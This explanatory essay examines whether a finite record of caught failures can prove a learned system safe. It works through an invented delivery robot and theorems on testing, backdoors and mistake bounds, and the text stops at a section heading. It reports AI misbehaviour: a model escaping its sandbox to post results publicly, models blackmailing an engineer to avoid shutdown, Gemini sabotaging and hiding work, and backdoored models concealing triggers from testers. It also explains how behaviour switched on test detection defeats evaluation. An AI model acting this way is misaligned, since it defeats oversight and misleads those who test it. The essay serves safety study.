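# Can a Finite Record of Caught Misbehaviour Establish a Learned System's Safety?

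## What a record of caught failures is, and what it might be asked to prove

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include chatbots, translation programs and much of the software in self-driving cars. Training gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until its outputs on many examples come close to those its developers want. Nobody chooses these numbers individually or can yet predict from them everything the system will do, so developers learn how it behaves largely by testing it.

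Developers test and correct a learned system in a loop. They run it in a range of situations and compare its behaviour with a standard. A failure is an observed instance of behaviour that the standard forbids. When the developers catch one, they make a correction, which is a change meant to remove the failure, usually further training on examples of the right behaviour. Then they test again. The record lists the tests run, failures caught and corrections made, and a clean record is a run of tests in which nobody saw a failure. Any record is finite, but a system may meet far more situations in use than anyone could list. The question is what the record can prove about the situations that nobody has tested.

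OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one cycle of catching and fixing a model's failures. During limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw behaviour that its existing tests had missed. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off outside networks, and posted the results to a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that watches whole sessions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before. OpenAI judged the remaining misses low in severity and resumed limited access.

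### The delivery robot

An invented example will illustrate the arithmetic. A company trains a robot to deliver parcels along pavements and across roads. In its first 2,000 test deliveries the robot fails 12 times, and the engineers sort these failures into ten kinds. In three of the failures, all of one kind, the robot stops in the middle of a cycle lane. The other nine kinds occur once each, and one is a collision with a wet glass door that was reflecting the street lamps at dusk. The engineers train the robot further on all ten kinds and test it again. This time it completes 10,000 deliveries without a failure. The company now plans a million deliveries, a hundred times as many as in the second test.

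### What a correction removes

A failure is a single event. It results from a defect, which is a lasting disposition to fail on some inputs, whether or not a test has ever revealed it. An input is whatever the system receives, which for the robot means its camera pictures, map and instructions. The feature of the input that sets off the failure is called the defect's trigger. For the collision, the trigger might be wet glass, reflected lamps, or something about that one door. The engineers have to guess at the defect because they saw only the collision.

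The engineers correct the robot by training it on pictures of the door paired with the right action, which shifts its internal numbers until it stops in time. Those numbers also determine what it does at every other door, so the correction spreads to inputs that were never in the training pictures, and the engineers do not control how far it spreads. The robot may now stop at that door but still hit others. It may have learned to tell a reflection from an opening, which would eliminate a whole kind of failure. Or it may have learned to rely on something peculiar to the test yard, such as the painted lines on the ground, and stop at glass doors only there. If the retest uses the same door in the same yard, the robot passes in all three cases.

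Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has measured how much this matters. Its researchers had put models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier models blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, with Claude Opus 4 having the highest rate, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

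The experiments that led to that result are more informative than the score. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of corrective training on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its misbehaviour over three such temptations. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining a very similar temptation reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader, held-out automated audit. Training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice worked as well on the temptations with one twenty-eighth of the text, and worked better on the audit. The researchers consider the narrow kind of training risky because it spoils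 the test as a way of detecting the defect while leaving much of the defect in place. They write that even the later models' 0% is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

Trying to correct a failure can also make it harder to detect. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared, then tried to train the behaviour away. Training against hostile test inputs left the behaviour in place and taught the models to conceal it better.

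### Three claims the record might support

People who call a system "safe" because of its test results may be making quite different claims, and the robot's 10,000 clean deliveries are much stronger evidence for some of those claims than for others.

To establish from tests alone that the system has no defect, the engineers would have to test every combination of circumstances that could trigger one. Suppose that only twenty yes-or-no features of a street matter, such as whether it is raining or whether a dog is present. They combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is 1,048,576, about a hundred times the number of clean tests. With thirty features, the figure passes a billion. If the engineers knew that every defect was triggered by the presence or absence of a single feature, and always appeared when triggered, they would need only two tests, one on a street with all twenty features and one on a street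 with none. The reduction from a million tests to two comes entirely from what the engineers already know about how defects arise, and the record does not supply that knowledge.

**The failure rate is below a stated number under a stated distribution.** Here the company concedes that the robot may have defects and claims only that it fails in, say, fewer than one delivery in a thousand. Statistics can turn a clean record into such a bound if the tests are a fair sample of future deliveries. The test distribution is how often each kind of situation arises in testing, and the deployment distribution is how often it arises in real use. Suppose the robot fails in one snowy delivery out of a hundred. If ten of the 10,000 tests took place in snow, it had a 90% chance of passing all ten. If 5% of the million real deliveries take place in snow, the company can expect about 500 failures from the same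 robot.

Even if the tests matched the weather in deployment, they would not establish the stronger claim. A robot that fails once in 50,000 deliveries has about an 82% chance of passing 10,000 representative tests, yet would fail about twenty times in a million deliveries. Those failures would bother few customers if they were parcels left at the wrong door.

**The system never causes a catastrophe on any allowed input.** A catastrophe is a failure so bad that it must not happen even once, such as driving into a child on a crossing. "Allowed" limits the claim to situations that the robot should be able to handle. A low average failure rate can't establish this claim, because even one catastrophe in a million deliveries refutes it. Establishing it requires a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof that no allowed input produces a catastrophe. Engineers can sometimes get part of such a guarantee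 easily. If a separate mechanical governor cuts the motor above walking pace, they can show, without testing the learned part, that the robot will never hit anyone at speed.

When developers cannot prove a system safe, they search for the worst case. An adversary is a person or program that looks for inputs on which the system fails. For the robot, it might be a simulator that keeps changing the lighting, the parked vans and the pedestrians until something goes wrong. The search also needs a catastrophe checker, a person or process that can judge whether an episode was catastrophic, such as an engineer who reviews the recording of each simulated delivery. In iterated adversarial training, the adversary finds failures, the developers train the system on them, and the process repeats. If a skilled adversary finds no failures, its attempts are better evidence about rare triggers than the same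 number of ordinary deliveries. They are poor evidence about the failure rate, because the adversary chooses inputs that are difficult rather than common.

A robot with no defects would also satisfy the other two claims, as long as the standard it meets forbids catastrophes. The reverse does not hold, because a robot that sometimes misreads a house number has a defect but may never hurt anyone.

### When behaviour depends on the test

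All of this assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case in which that was false. American emissions tests put a car on rollers and run it through a published sequence of speeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how Volkswagen's software detected this sequence and switched the engine into a mode that met the limits for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the engine ran in another mode, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the standard. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States carried such software, and each was a false pass, meaning a defective system that a test accepts.

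More tests on the same rollers would have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* concludes that it took nonstandard testing to reveal what Volkswagen had done. A software update that the company sent to existing cars in 2014 did not correct the problem. It used the angle of the steering wheel to detect a test more reliably, although the company told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

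Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so it was not a learned system, but a system can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to keep replication slow and checked its speed in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. Selecting against fast replication only in tests had favoured organisms that did well in tests, and training applies the same general kind of pressure.

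Evaluation awareness is behaviour that depends on signs of whether a test is under way. Some researchers use the phrase only for the ability to tell evaluation from deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way and measured the ability in 12 language models. Each model classified transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect discrimination earns 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

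It is less clear whether models act on their ability to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

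A calculation by Kovařík and colleagues shows how much the value of a clean test record depends on whether a system can tell tests from use. They imagine a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests before it is put to use. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers do not share. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, the clean record lowers that chance to below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from use and writes insecure code only in use, it passes every test, just as a harmless one does. The chance that this assistant is misaligned then stays at 50%, however many tests it passes.

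### Two ways to read the same record

Many developers hold that each corrected failure makes a system safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses this to justify releasing systems in steps, with developers learning from the current system how to make the next one safe. There are good reasons for this view. Common defects tend to surface first, so those that survive several rounds of correction should be rarer. At its original rate, the robot would have failed about 60 times in 10,000 deliveries, but it did not fail once. OpenAI also reports that its long-running model's improvement on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use.

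Others take each caught failure as a sign of how much the testing has missed. Nothing about the training that gave the robot ten kinds of defect limited the number to ten. Nine of them turned up only once, and an ecologist who netted ten species in a pond, nine of them as single specimens, would suspect that the pond held many more. This comparison is established in software testing, which *STADS* (2018) treats as the discovery of species, using ecologists' estimators. New searches do keep finding failures. After Anthropic had reported its progress on blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure, found by testing models from six developers in new simulated settings. In one setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers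 tuned the scenarios to produce failures, so these figures do not show how often such failures happen in practice or that the blackmail correction failed.

The two views are compatible up to a point, because a robot can improve a great deal and still have many defects. They differ mainly over corrections that only hide a defect, which make the record cleaner without making the robot safer, and over how much harm the next failure will do. A company can wait until its robot is in service to find and correct its trouble with house numbers, but it can't wait that long to find a failure that endangers the child on the crossing.

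## Proofs that finite testing cannot identify a safe system

One collision would refute the claim that the robot never drives into a child, but no number of safe deliveries can prove it, because each delivery shows only what happened that time. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the cases people have seen do not logically imply anything about the cases they have not. The sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow that it will rise tomorrow. In the 1930s Karl Popper built a theory of science on this asymmetry between refuting and proving a general claim. On his account, scientists try to refute general laws and provisionally keep the ones that survive, but never verify them.

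### Two rules that fit the same record

Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) by inventing a colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule implies that any emerald not examined before the date is blue. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence leaves open which of several rules is true.

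"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on the language one starts from. An object is "bleen" if it is examined before the date and is blue, or is not examined before then and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to trust words that have worked well in past predictions, as "green" has and "grue" has not.

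That solution works poorly for a learned system. The robot's clean record fits both "stop at glass doors" and "stop at glass doors in the test yard". The first rule is shorter in English, but which one the robot learns depends on which its training reaches more easily, not on its length in English.

Every science draws general conclusions from a finite number of observations, so if Hume's point alone were a reason to reject the robot's record, it would be a reason to reject all evidence about anything. People trust a bridge that engineers have tested with only a few loads because the engineers have a theory of steel, according to which a beam that holds ten tonnes also holds five. To judge the robot's record, we similarly need to know which extra assumptions would justify extending it to untested inputs, and how good the reasons are for believing those assumptions about a particular system.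 Several recent theorems help because proving them required stating exactly when the record can't be extended.

### Systems that no test can tell apart

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises underdetermination in AI testing. A hypothesis describes how a system would act in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a set of tests if each possible test result has the same probability under both. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that the tests cannot distinguish from the true one. A test record can at best narrow the possibilities to this set, which may include descriptions of both safe and dangerous systems.

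The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the tests cover only a finite part of the possible interactions. Second, systems can be expressive enough to vary their behaviour with any signal that correlates with being tested, which Santos-Grueiro calls evaluation awareness. Third, two of the possible systems act alike in every tested interaction but differently in some others. No test within that finite part can tell these two apart. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses. Both factors are the same for the two systems, so every transcript is equally likely from either. No method of telling the systems apart from their transcripts can therefore beat random guessing, however many times the tests are repeated.

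The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two systems match on every test, the tests cannot separate them, so the proof would hold without evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness gives a reason to take the third assumption seriously, because a system that can recognise tests needs only one internal switch to behave well in all of them. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and notes that testers might be able to identify a system if the range of possible systems were very narrow, for instance if none of them could represent context.

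A simulation shows how differently two such systems can behave in use. An agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the safe bridge in every test layout, but appear only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a shortcut through it when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In real use, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. Since guardrails were missing from half of those runs, the second agent must have failed in nearly every run without them. The tests missed this because every layout had guardrails, and a tester who thought to remove them would almost certainly have exposed the agent with a single layout.

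Santos-Grueiro then built such a switch into Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model whose weights anyone can download. The model received the same requests under two opening instructions, one describing the session as an evaluation and the other as normal use. Further training taught it to print a "refuse" label under the first and a "comply" label under the second. On new requests it chose the right label every time, so a tester who always used the evaluation instruction would have seen only "refuse" labels.

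The switch largely stopped working when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning. Over 2,880 trials, the model gave the intended label in 15.9% and printed no valid label in two-thirds. Only one of the 1,440 trials meant to signal normal use produced "comply". Santos-Grueiro reads the drop from 100% to 15.9% as a measure of how little the original test revealed about the model. However, much of the drop comes from the model no longer following the output format, and the behaviour that remained was mostly cautious.

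The experiment is also meant to answer the objection that training tends to favour simple rules, and a rule with a switch is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and ordinary training methods were enough to install the switch. This shows that a common type of network can contain one. But the examples spelled out both behaviours, and in ordinary training nobody supplies examples of how to misbehave once the test is over. The objection therefore still mostly stands, and settling it would require experiments with more natural training.

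Correcting the system between tests does not remove the problem either. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a system that changes between rounds of testing. Suppose the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and testers check inputs 0 to n in round n. If the system is right on exactly those inputs in each round and wrong on all the others, it scores 100% every time but is always wrong on infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that this is likely to arise by accident, but it would happen if each correction fixed only the failures that testers had found. The value of a long series of corrections therefore depends on the extent to which each one also corrects the system's behaviour on untested inputs.

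Santos-Grueiro also proves a more hopeful result, which limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in real use, however it works inside. The limit depends on how much the system's inputs reveal about which setting it is in. If it meets tests and real uses equally often, this leakage ranges from 0 bits, when the inputs reveal nothing, to 1 bit, when they reveal everything. At 0.007 bits, the probability of any given action can differ by at most about 0.1 between the two settings. Making tests more realistic therefore helps with common failures. This approach is hopeless for catastrophes, because to lower the limit to one in a million, developers would have to keep the leakage below a trillionth of a bit, and the language models that Li and colleagues studied could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance.

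### How wrong an estimate from random tests can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a company might misjudge its system if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Knowing that two systems are hard to tell apart is not enough to determine the size of this error.

In one thought experiment, a safe system and an unsafe one behave identically except on inputs containing a hidden trigger. The trigger appears with probability at most ε in a random test and at least δ in a real use. Every use has a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (worst possible), and the trigger raises the unsafe system's average loss by L. The tester receives one of the two systems, runs m random tests on it and estimates its average loss in real use.

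The safe and unsafe systems give different test results only if a test contains the trigger. The probability that all m tests miss it is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In real use, the unsafe system's average loss is at least δL higher, because a fraction δ of uses contain the trigger and its loss on each of those is L higher.

Now let a coin toss decide which system the tester receives. The estimate falls either on the safe system's side of the midpoint between the two losses or on the unsafe system's side. If it falls on the wrong side, it is off by at least half the gap, which is δL/2. When no trigger has appeared the tester can only guess, and guesses wrong half the time, so the probability of landing on the wrong side is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. Multiplying the two gives an average error of at least

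(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two systems, so for at least one of them the expected error is that large or larger.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 100,000, so that ε = 0.00001, and the tester runs 10,000 tests. Then (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905. In the extreme case δ = L = 1, every real use contains the trigger and every triggered use is a total loss. The true answer is then either 0 or 1, and the expected error is at least 0.905/4, or about 0.23. The formula gives 0.25 without any tests, so 10,000 clean tests barely reduce it. It falls to 0.09 after 100,000 tests and to about 0.01 after 300,000. The formula also understates the error. When no trigger appears, the tester must report the same number for both systems, and the distances from that number to 0 and to 1 total at least 1. The average error after 10,000 tests is therefore at least 0.45.

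The delivery robot is a milder case. It met snow in 0.1% of its tests and will meet it in 5% of its deliveries. If the trigger is the one snowy scene in a hundred that it misreads, ε is again 0.00001, δ is 0.0005 and L is 1. The formula gives an expected error of about 0.00011 per delivery, or 113 failures in a million deliveries, when the true number is either none or about 500. Srivastava also uses the example of a self-driving car in snow. The problem arises whenever some condition is rarer in testing than in use, even if the trigger isn't a trick and the system doesn't recognise tests.

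### Testers who choose their inputs

The remedy for the robot is to test it in the snow. The formula above applies only when testers take whatever inputs come up by chance, so it doesn't cover an engineer who deliberately picks a snowy day.

Srivastava proves a separate bound for testers who choose every input in the light of the results so far. It relies on a trigger that follows no recognisable pattern. Imagine that every possible input carries a secret lottery number between 0 and 1, and that the trigger is present whenever the number is below ε. The system can compute these numbers from a formula with m secret coefficients, so it needs no stored list. However cleverly the tester chooses, each new input has probability ε of containing the trigger, and m choices find one with probability at most mε. The same reasoning as before gives an expected error of at least

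(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The bound now has ε in front instead of δ. A lottery makes triggers as rare in real use as in testing, so the unsafe system is worse in use by only εL on average. With ε = 0.00001, 10,000 chosen inputs and L = 1, the bound is about 0.000002, which is a hundred thousand times smaller than 0.23. The tester may well miss the trigger, but customers will rarely meet it either. It would still come up about ten times in a million deliveries, which is unacceptable if it makes the robot hit someone.

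A trigger can be common in deployment and still escape a tester who searches for it only if someone in deployment can produce it and the tester cannot. Srivastava arranges this with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly reverse. Each input consists of a code and a password, and the trigger is present when the function turns the password into the code. If both are 128 bits long, the probability that a random pair matches is about 3 in 10³⁹. The key holder can find the right password for any code, so every input in deployment can contain the trigger and δ is 1. A tester with realistic computing power can do practically no better than random guessing at telling the safe system from the unsafe one.

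Srivastava has to assume that trapdoor functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe. The result also holds only if the tester cannot run the function forwards. A tester who could would pick any password, compute the matching code and set off the trigger on the first attempt. Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails in that case. Srivastava also shows that a tester with even an imperfect probe of the system's internal state can escape the limits on black-box testing.

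### Planted backdoors

The cryptographic argument comes from work on backdoors, hidden triggers that somebody installs on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a company that pays an outside contractor to train a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The contractor wants to be able to change any decision later without the company noticing.

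Their method uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The contractor adds a component that checks the fine details of the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. The altered classifier therefore differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, the company cannot feasibly find such an input. The construction works for any classifier. It is also more secure than the code-and-password scheme, because being able to check signatures does not help anyone forge them.

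A company that could read the classifier's internal numbers might spot the added component. But Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors in some simple kinds of network, which start from randomly chosen internal features. Under a further cryptographic assumption, the company would miss these backdoors even if it read the internal numbers.

These results show that even a highly skilled adversary may fail to find an existing trigger. They matter most to a company that buys its robot's software from a supplier it does not trust. They are not evidence that training on ordinary data produces triggers of this kind, which depend on a signature scheme that a robot would be very unlikely to learn from pictures of pavements.

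### When the checker can read the program

All these testers lack information, because they see what the system does but not how it works. A checker who could read the whole program would have that information but would face a different obstacle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every question about what programs compute is also undecidable, unless it has the same answer for all programs.

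*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no procedure can always tell whether a program is harmful. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out and then does something harmful. The program is harmless if the computation never stops. A procedure that could always identify harmful programs would therefore also determine which computations stop, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every computation.

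Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this construction and imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program before letting it run. The requirement is that a program must never open a certain safe, and the gatekeeper may accept only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program opens the safe, a log of the steps leading to that moment proves the violation. But no set of checkable rules can supply a proof for every program that never opens the safe without also approving some program that does. This makes Hume's asymmetry a theorem, which holds even if the gatekeeper has the complete code and unlimited time. If the requirement is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, evidence cannot always confirm a violation either, because a program that has not answered yet may only be slow.

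In one example, a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸ but not proved. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and saw nothing wrong. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

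A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit and watch what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be right about every program and also be much faster than running the program to the limit. If the checker were that fast, a program could run it on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

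### Why proofs about particular systems remain possible

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program. Each program still has a yes-or-no answer, and somebody may find a proof of it. For example, a program with no instruction for opening the safe will never open it. The Goldbach program could be certified if somebody proved the conjecture.

A gatekeeper also does not have to judge every program, because it can reject the ones that are hard to check. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that extend its core. A verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, which means it rejects some safe programs too. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with miniature programs that have only a few internal states, using a check that admits a program only if no forbidden operation appears anywhere in it. The check admitted no dangerous programs. It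 admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Safety is decidable for many existing learned systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network with an input of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If the input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output. This is infeasible in practice, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ different pictures. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems out of parts with proven properties, and putting a hard limit on the number of steps whenever a network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent. They also warn that a system whose safety is decidable may still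 turn out to be unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that this escape is too narrow for a highly general system that rewrites itself. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle, though the computation can be infeasible. Checking a property across all finite systems at once is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, and a system that rewrites itself without restriction might turn into any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no general method can tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next such change. These results have little bearing on a developer who wants to prove something about one finished network. Gumbau Mezquita grants that they also do not apply if the developer permits only a small set of changes that cannot break the property. They are still a useful warning about correction, because each round of training produces a new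 system and a proof about the old one may not hold for it.

### Which systems the theorems concern

Whenever a finite set of tests leaves some input untried, there is a possible system that would give the same test results and fail on that input. This underdetermination affects every system, including a pocket calculator, so it cannot by itself be a reason to trust the robot less than the calculator.

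Srivastava's bound for random tests applies whenever the system might have a trigger that is rarer in testing than in use, as snow was for the robot. Developers of ordinary systems have more reason to worry about this bound than any other, and they can do more about it, by testing in conditions they have neglected.

The lottery trigger, the code and password, and the signature backdoor all belong to systems built to defeat a tester. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

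The undecidability theorems establish that every general checker fails on some program, and the programs in the proofs were again written for the purpose. Such programs seem to be rare otherwise. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of eight steps missed 30%, one of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and one of 128 steps missed none.

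Training, however, does not draw programs at random. Like the selection that acted on the digital organisms, it can favour a system that does well only in tests, even without a malicious author. How often training produces such a system depends on the training process, which none of these proofs covers.

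## When repeated correction converges, and what it costs

The impossibility proofs mostly concern a tester who examines a finished system. For a system that keeps learning while it works, mathematicians can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes under some learning methods, even if an adversary chooses every input. Unlike a bound on the failure rate, this limit needs no assumption about how often each situation arises.

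### A limit on the number of mistakes

Suppose the robot has to decide at every doorway whether to stop, and after each decision someone tells it whether it was right. Suppose also that the right decision always follows one of N candidate rules, but the robot does not know which. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the rules that have been right every time so far. At each doorway, the robot follows the majority of the rules on the list. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and the robot crosses them off.

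After one mistake at most N/2 rules remain, after two at most N/4, and after k at most N/2ᵏ. The true rule is never wrong, so it always stays on the list, and N/2ᵏ can't fall below 1. The robot therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however many doorways it meets. Nick Littlestone built a general theory of such mistake bounds in 1988.

With N = 2²⁰, or about a million candidate rules, the limit is 20 mistakes. If the delivery robot had learned in this way from the start, with a correction after each of its 12 failures, it could fail at most eight more times. Those failures could come in the next eight deliveries, be spread over a million, or never happen. The 10,000 clean deliveries may not have lowered that limit. As many as 256 rules can survive 12 mistakes, and if all of them call for stopping at every door in the test yard, stopping there eliminates none of them.

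The limit is low only because the list of rules is short. If the list instead contained every possible way of assigning "stop" or "go" to the 2²⁰ combinations of twenty street features, the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules would be 1,048,576. The theorem would then allow one mistake for every combination, which guarantees nothing. If the engineers know that the right decision depends on whether a single feature is present, there are only 40 rules, and the robot makes at most five mistakes. A neural network with a billion 16-bit internal numbers could represent up to 2 to the power of 16 billion rules, which gives a limit of 16 billion mistakes. Even that limit does not apply to ordinary network training, because it does not keep a list of rules and take votes.

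When there are infinitely many possible rules, log₂ N no longer gives a useful limit on the number of mistakes. Littlestone replaced it with what is now called the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This can be infinite even for simple rules. Suppose a robot should brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some exact distance, which it has to learn. The adversary always puts the obstacle in the middle of the range still in doubt and, whatever the robot does, declares the opposite to be right. Each mistake halves the range but never eliminates it, so the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever.

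An adversary with less control over the inputs can do less damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on mistakes when the inputs are random enough that the adversary can't aim at single points. For rules as simple as the braking rule, the number of mistakes then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

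### Success that nobody can announce

In a 1967 theory of learning a language from examples, E. Mark Gold had already studied learners that succeed without knowing it. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the right one. For example, a learner that always guesses "exactly the sentences heard so far" will be right about any finite language once it has heard every sentence, but it can never rule out hearing a new one. Gold contrasted this with finite identification, in which the learner must announce that it has finished. A company that wants to declare its robot safe needs finite identification.

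Gold also proved that some things can't be learned from correct examples alone. Suppose the robot has to learn the highest kerb it may climb, in whole centimetres, and there may be no limit. It sees only kerbs it is allowed to climb. If it always guesses the highest kerb seen so far, it will be wrong for ever if there is no limit. If it ever concludes that there is no limit, it may be wrong, and seeing more permitted kerbs will never reveal the mistake. Seeing one forbidden kerb would show that there is a limit. A learner can therefore learn things from a record of caught failures that it couldn't learn from any number of successes.

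### Searching every environment for a catastrophe

A single mistake is too many if it is catastrophic. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model in which a system can learn from catastrophes without causing any in real use.

The system acts in a series of episodes, such as deliveries. Each episode produces a transcript of what the system observed and did, and a score between 0 and 1. A catastrophe checker can judge any transcript, including an invented one, so training can begin before the first real delivery. The checker is too slow to consult during a real delivery, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. Christiano assumes that some policy, meaning a complete way of choosing actions, never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

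Before each real episode, the developers harden the system. They run it in every possible environment and have the checker judge the transcripts. If they find a catastrophe, they add it to the training data with a score of −1 and start the search again. Once they find none, the real episode can begin.

This loop ends for the same reason that the halving algorithm stops making mistakes. The system learns from each catastrophe found, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes. With the halving algorithm and 2²⁰ candidate rules, the developers would find at most 20 catastrophes, all of them in simulation. The last search covers every environment and finds no catastrophe, so it amounts to a worst-case guarantee. It also shows that the system has converged, which Gold's learner could not announce about itself.

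The search is the slow part. If the twenty street features stay fixed for a whole delivery, there are about a million environments to try. A checker who spent a minute on each recording would need two years of continuous work to complete one search. If the features can change at ten moments during the delivery, the number of environments rises to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Each further moment multiplies that number by about a million. Christiano called this exponential search the algorithm's big problem.

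One reader of the proposal objected that a policy safe in every environment may not exist. If the environment can do anything and the checker judges only the outcome, some environment will cause a catastrophe whatever the system does. For example, a lorry could push the parked robot into the child. The developers would then have to restrict the environments or have the checker judge the robot's decision as well as the outcome.

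Christiano's definition of a catastrophic transcript partly addresses both. It requires that the system made a catastrophically bad decision and that its observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle. To avoid the objection, the checker must ask whether what the robot's cameras showed was enough to know that its action would cause serious harm. This guarantee is weaker than it first seemed, because a child might still be hurt even if the robot never makes a catastrophic decision.

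The checker also has to be competent enough to recognise such decisions. A powerful system might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a human judge. For these systems, Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training as the checker.

### Replacing the search with an adversary

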